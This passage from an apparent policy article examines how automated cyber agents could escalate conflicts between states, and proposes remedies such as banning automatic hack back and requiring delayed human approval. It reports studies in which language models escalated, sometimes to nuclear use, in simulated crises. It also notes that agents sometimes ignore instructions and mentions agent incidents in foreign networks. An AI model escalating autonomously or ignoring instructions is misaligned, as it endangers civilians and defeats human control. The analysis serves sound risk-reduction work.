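All these routes are more dangerous if each side's software responds to the other's. Suppose each side's agents answer every attack with one 1.2 times as strong. After n replies, the attacks are 1.2ⁿ times as strong as the first. Thirty replies at ten seconds each take five minutes and make the attacks about 237 times as strong. If each reply is only 0.8 times as strong as the attack it answers, the exchange dies out.

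| How the two sides reply | Level after 30 exchanges |
|---|---|
| Both at 1.2 times | 237 times the starting level |
| One at 1.5 times, the other at 0.8 | 15 times |
| One at 1.2 times, the other at 0.8 | About half |
| Both at 0.8 times | About a thousandth |

The two middle rows show that one restrained side can sometimes calm an aggressive one, because the exchange shrinks if the product of the two reply rates is below 1.

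An exchange of cyberattacks can grow even if neither side is aggressive. If each side tries to match the damage it has suffered but overestimates that damage by a fifth, each reply will be 1.2 times as damaging as the attack it answers. Overestimates are likely because a victim sees every failed login and broken service, while the attacker knows only what it meant to do.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. Nobody has measured reply rates between states' agents, and there is no common scale for comparing a stolen database with a power cut. A 237-fold increase would also require a huge number of targets that the agents could already reach, and a real exchange would probably slow down as those ran out.

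Healey and Singh take the same idea from control theory, the study of systems that respond to their own outputs. They call the strength of the reply "gain" and the delay before it "lag", and think high gain and long lag both make war more likely. A long lag is dangerous because a state may not realise it is being punished for something it did months ago. By that reasoning, quick agents could make an exchange easier to follow. But political leaders would still need hours to meet and agree on what to do, and in two hours, agents that respond every ten seconds could complete 720 exchanges.

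### Flash war and the flash crash

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security calls a conflict that escalates this way a "flash war". He compared it to sudden crashes in financial markets in an article carried by CNAS (2018) and in a later interview with 80,000 Hours.

The best-known crash happened on 6 May 2010. According to the US regulators' joint report, a large automated sale of stock-market futures began when buyers were already scarce. Fast trading programs bought the futures and resold them to each other within seconds, and prices fell sharply. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts the losses at about $1 trillion. The futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Within the hour, share prices had regained most of their losses. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, and regulators introduced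 automatic pauses, or circuit breakers, for individual shares.

The comparison with automated trading in some ways overstates the danger of cyber conflict, because a trading program can sell any share at any moment, while an attacking agent must first gain access to a system. But falling prices attract bargain hunters, who slow the fall, and all traders can see the same prices.

In other ways, the comparison with financial markets makes cyber conflict look too safe. Scharre points out that battlefields have no circuit breakers. No exchange can pause both states' agents, and no regulator can undo the damage they have already done to a hospital. A state that paused its own agents would also have to trust the other side to do the same.

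Comparisons of this kind can also mislead by focusing attention on the worst cases, or on things unlikely to happen at all. A researcher interviewed in Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026) says that analogies with Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September have had this effect. The term "flash war" could do the same. The comparison with the 2010 flash crash helps explain why speed matters, but it provides no evidence about how likely a war is.

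### MonsterMind

At least one government seems to have considered automatic retaliation. In August 2014 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor who had leaked the agency's documents, told Wired magazine about a programme called MonsterMind. It would detect foreign cyberattacks from patterns in internet traffic and block them automatically. It could also fire back without human involvement.

Snowden's main objection to MonsterMind was that attackers route their traffic through other countries. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital." He also objected that MonsterMind would have to read virtually all private communications entering the United States from abroad.

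There is little public evidence about MonsterMind. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* attributes the account to interviews with Snowden and describes MonsterMind as still "in the works". SecurityWeek's *NSA Has New Cyberwarfare Tool, Snowden Documents Show* says a leaked document revealed it. The NSA declined to discuss it. Nobody seems to have published a document describing how it worked, and there is no public evidence that the NSA finished it or that it ever struck anyone.

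In the same interview, Snowden said that in 2012 the NSA tried to hack a major internet router in Syria, broke it by mistake and temporarily cut off much of the country's internet access. If that is true, the agency's own specialists could not reliably predict how their actions would affect a foreign network, and an automatic system would have had far less time to check.

Duck of Minerva's *Monstermind or the Doomsday Machine?*, a critique written that month, finds nothing legally or morally wrong with MonsterMind automatically blocking an attack, but objects to it automatically counterattacking. That is still a sensible place to draw the line, because blocking happens on the defender's own network, where a mistake mostly harms the defender.

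### Why hacking has seldom led to war

The historical record supports researchers who doubt that hacking leads to war. Borghard and Lonergan cite a survey of incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014 in which most responses were mild and stayed close to the level of the original attack. They found only two cases in which a state answered hacking with military force, an American drone campaign in 2015 and an Israeli air strike in 2019. Both targeted members of armed groups, the Islamic State and Hamas respectively, and neither widened the conflict.

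They give four reasons.

- A state may have no suitable attack ready when a crisis begins, because it has to break into each important target in advance. Defenders can also close the way in at any time. The head of US Cyber Command said in 2019 that the command's tools rarely lasted six months.
- The damage is usually limited and often temporary. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power companies cut off 225,000 customers, but only for several hours.
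- An attack has a cost for the attacker, because it reveals the tool and may end a valuable spying operation.
- Governments are reluctant to answer an attack that killed nobody with one that will.

These limits also create pauses while each side rebuilds its access or works out who attacked it. Borghard and Lonergan think the pauses leave time for tempers to cool and diplomats to talk.

Public opinion may also help prevent escalation. In surveys by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were much less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage, such as destroying a power plant. The Monkey Cage (2018) reports an experiment in which 800 people responded to an imaginary crisis. About 52% chose to calm it, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose an escalatory offensive response. Members of the public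 don't make these decisions, and an imaginary crisis is less frightening than a real one, but the results fit what governments have done.

Hacking can even replace violence. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled air strikes that might have caused about 150 casualties and approved a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems instead. Iran did not respond with violence. Healey and Jervis accept that hacking works as this kind of "pressure release" in peacetime, or when both sides want to avoid a war.

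They doubt that it would work in a severe crisis, because a government that believes war is coming anyway has good reason to disable the enemy's communications first. They also see a risk in Kreps and Schneider's finding, because an enemy may think it can safely try a destructive cyberattack if Americans would not take one very seriously.

There have been too few severe crises to settle whether automated cyber conflict could escalate between states. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* notes that no two nuclear-armed peers had used cyber operations against each other during a military crisis. India and Pakistan later fought for four days in May 2025, but most of the hacking that became public was minor. Conditions may be getting worse. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, said in May 2026 that the risk of miscalculation was as high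 as she had seen in three decades, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats*.

### Would the restraint survive automation?

The reasons for restraint would not all weaken equally if agents responded by themselves.

| Reason for restraint | With people in charge | If agents respond alone |
|---|---|---|
| Access takes time to prepare | A state may have nothing ready in a crisis | Weaker, because agents can break into some networks within hours |
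| Damage is limited | Victims rarely feel forced to retaliate | Similar for one attack, weaker for hundreds at once |
| Attacks use up tools and reveal spies | Officials weigh the loss | Weaker, if agents can replace tools cheaply |
| Attribution is slow | Tempers cool during the investigation | Gone, if agents act on the first evidence |
| States rarely answer hacking with bombs | Leaders decide | Unchanged, as long as people control the weapons |

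Of the reasons Borghard and Lonergan gave for doubting that cyber operations lead to escalation, the time needed to prepare an attack has changed most since they wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day to take over AISI's Zero Energy test network. Military networks and power stations are harder to enter, partly because many of them are not connected to the internet and run unusual equipment. But a state that enters a crisis with no attack ready might now have one by the next day.

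The pauses in cyber operations are the most fragile safeguard against escalation. They came from the difficulty of the work, not from any government's decision, so they could disappear without anyone noticing. Jon Lindsay suggested in an ISSF scholarly roundtable on Buchanan's book that "awareness of the cybersecurity dilemma may help to disarm it." Given time, officials can reconsider why a foreign spy is in their network, but an agent will do so only if its designers built it to.

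The best reason to doubt that agents could start a war on their own is that leaders still decide whether to send soldiers to fight. But agents could leave those leaders in a much worse position. If two countries' agents disabled ports and phone networks in both countries overnight, leaders would have to decide quickly what to do, with the public already demanding a response and nobody sure who began it.

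Automation could also reduce the danger. Healey and Singh suggest that AI might produce safer software, repair flaws and detect attacks early, so that fewer attacks do enough damage to warrant a response. If a swarm contains an intruder within a minute, its government has less reason to retaliate. Defensive agents that work only inside their own networks therefore probably make escalation less likely overall, even though they may increase the pressure on attackers to use their access. The serious risk comes from agents that respond outside their own networks.

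### Language models in simulated crises

Several groups have tested how language models behave when they make decisions for states. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a model each run an imaginary country for 14 turns. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear strikes. One of the three starting scenarios involved a cyberattack. All five models tested tended to escalate, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, and the study had no human players for comparison.

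Later in 2024, *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on many choices but could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario strongly affected their behaviour.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 foreign-policy scenarios in their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recommended escalation less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro and some open models. The models often gave less escalatory advice to Russia and China than to the United States and Britain. In the feedback example, a country's reply rate could therefore change if a ministry switched to another supplier's model.

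In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. No model gave in, although they sometimes reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive when the game had a deadline. The deadline effect is the finding most relevant to conflict at machine speed, where agents would always be short of time.

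These studies are weak evidence of how often a cyber agent would escalate. The models were playing national leaders and choosing from lists of dramatic options, while a blue agent decides whether to block a connection. A model may also escalate in a crisis game because it treats the game as fiction and plays for drama, or because it predicts that aggression will win. The studies are better evidence that models differ, that small changes in a situation can alter their choices, and that training a model to be polite in conversation doesn't guarantee restraint in a crisis.

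A more useful experiment would put two countries' attacking and defending agents on a shared cyber range, add a simulated neutral hospital that both could damage, and measure how strongly each side responded. No such study seems to be public, though AISI already has most of the equipment.

### What could keep an exchange from growing

#### No automatic hack back

The simplest remedy is to forbid agents to retaliate outside their own networks. Unlike most arms control, this works even if only one side adopts it, because the automatic exchange ends when one side's agents don't retaliate, however aggressive the other side is. The restrained side can still block attacks at machine speed, and its government can still retaliate later.

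The rule barely weakens defence, because striking back rarely stops an attack that comes from hijacked computers. It needs a clear definition of a state's own network, which is difficult when a ministry rents computers from a foreign cloud company. It also needs technical enforcement, such as blocking agents' outgoing connections, because agents sometimes ignore instructions.

Private companies could weaken the rule. US law generally forbids them to hack back, but proposals in both the United States and Britain would let companies do more. In *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026), Hüsch and Coventry consider warrants that would let companies carry out otherwise unlawful operations for the British state. Carefully limited warrants would keep a person responsible for each operation. But a foreign government that found the intruder would still have to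 work out whether it was dealing with a company, a criminal or the British state.

#### A human decision that takes time

Governments could also require a person to approve any action in a foreign network. Approval isn't enough by itself if that person has only a few minutes and relies on the same software for advice. In a fictional scenario published by the US military's National Defense University (NDU Press, 2018), leaders approve every step, yet the crisis escalates within five minutes. At 5.15 a.m. American leaders follow an AI adviser's recommendation to make a show of force. A Chinese AI adviser interprets this as preparation for an attack and recommends striking first, and Chinese leaders agree at 5.20.

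A better rule would set a minimum delay and require evidence that the agent did not supply, such as an intelligence agency's independent attribution. This would restore the pauses that Borghard and Lonergan describe. A government that waited might miss its chance to disable an attacker's machines, but it could still disconnect its own.

The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* says that Australia is investing in autonomous cyber capabilities and must use them consistently with international law. A state that claims self-defence has to be able to explain what it was defending itself against, which is hard if no official knew about the attack until after its systems had responded.

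#### Hotlines and UN norms

The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use their nuclear risk reduction centres to communicate about cyber incidents. Healey and Jervis think the direct link between the White House and the Kremlin is useful for political messages but not for managing a fast-moving crisis. At ten seconds each, 30 exchanges between agents would take five minutes, which is less time than officials would need to agree who should make the call. A hotline would be useful after the agents had stopped, when each government needed to ask whether the other had meant to attack.

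UN members have also endorsed 11 voluntary norms that a group of government experts proposed in 2015. Under these norms, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure or attack cyber emergency response teams. Before blaming anyone for an incident, they should consider all the relevant information, including the difficulty of attribution. An agent that retaliates within seconds can hardly do that, so diplomats can already cite this norm against systems like MonsterMind.

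The norms are easy to evade. Healey and Jervis note that neither North Korea's attack on Sony in 2014 nor Russia's interference in the 2016 US election technically broke the American version of the rule on critical infrastructure. They see little prospect of norms that are specific, binding and global, and recommend settling for two of the three.

#### The United States and China

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* found in 2020 that the United States and China had no crisis channel specifically for cyber incidents. It also found no evidence that China had carefully studied the risk of mistaking spying for preparation to attack. In September 2026, after a summit, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, the US Treasury Secretary said the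 two presidents had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

An incident channel would be valuable if one country's agent got into the other's networks by mistake, because the first government could admit the error before the second decided how to respond. For that to work, officials would have to notice and report what their agents had done much sooner than AISI and Anthropic did after the incidents in July.

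The two governments could also tell each other that their agents never act in foreign networks without a named official's approval. Neither could verify the promise, and both would go on spying. But if an American agent then appeared to attack a Chinese port at machine speed, Beijing would have some reason to suspect a malfunction or a forgery, and to call Washington before it responded.
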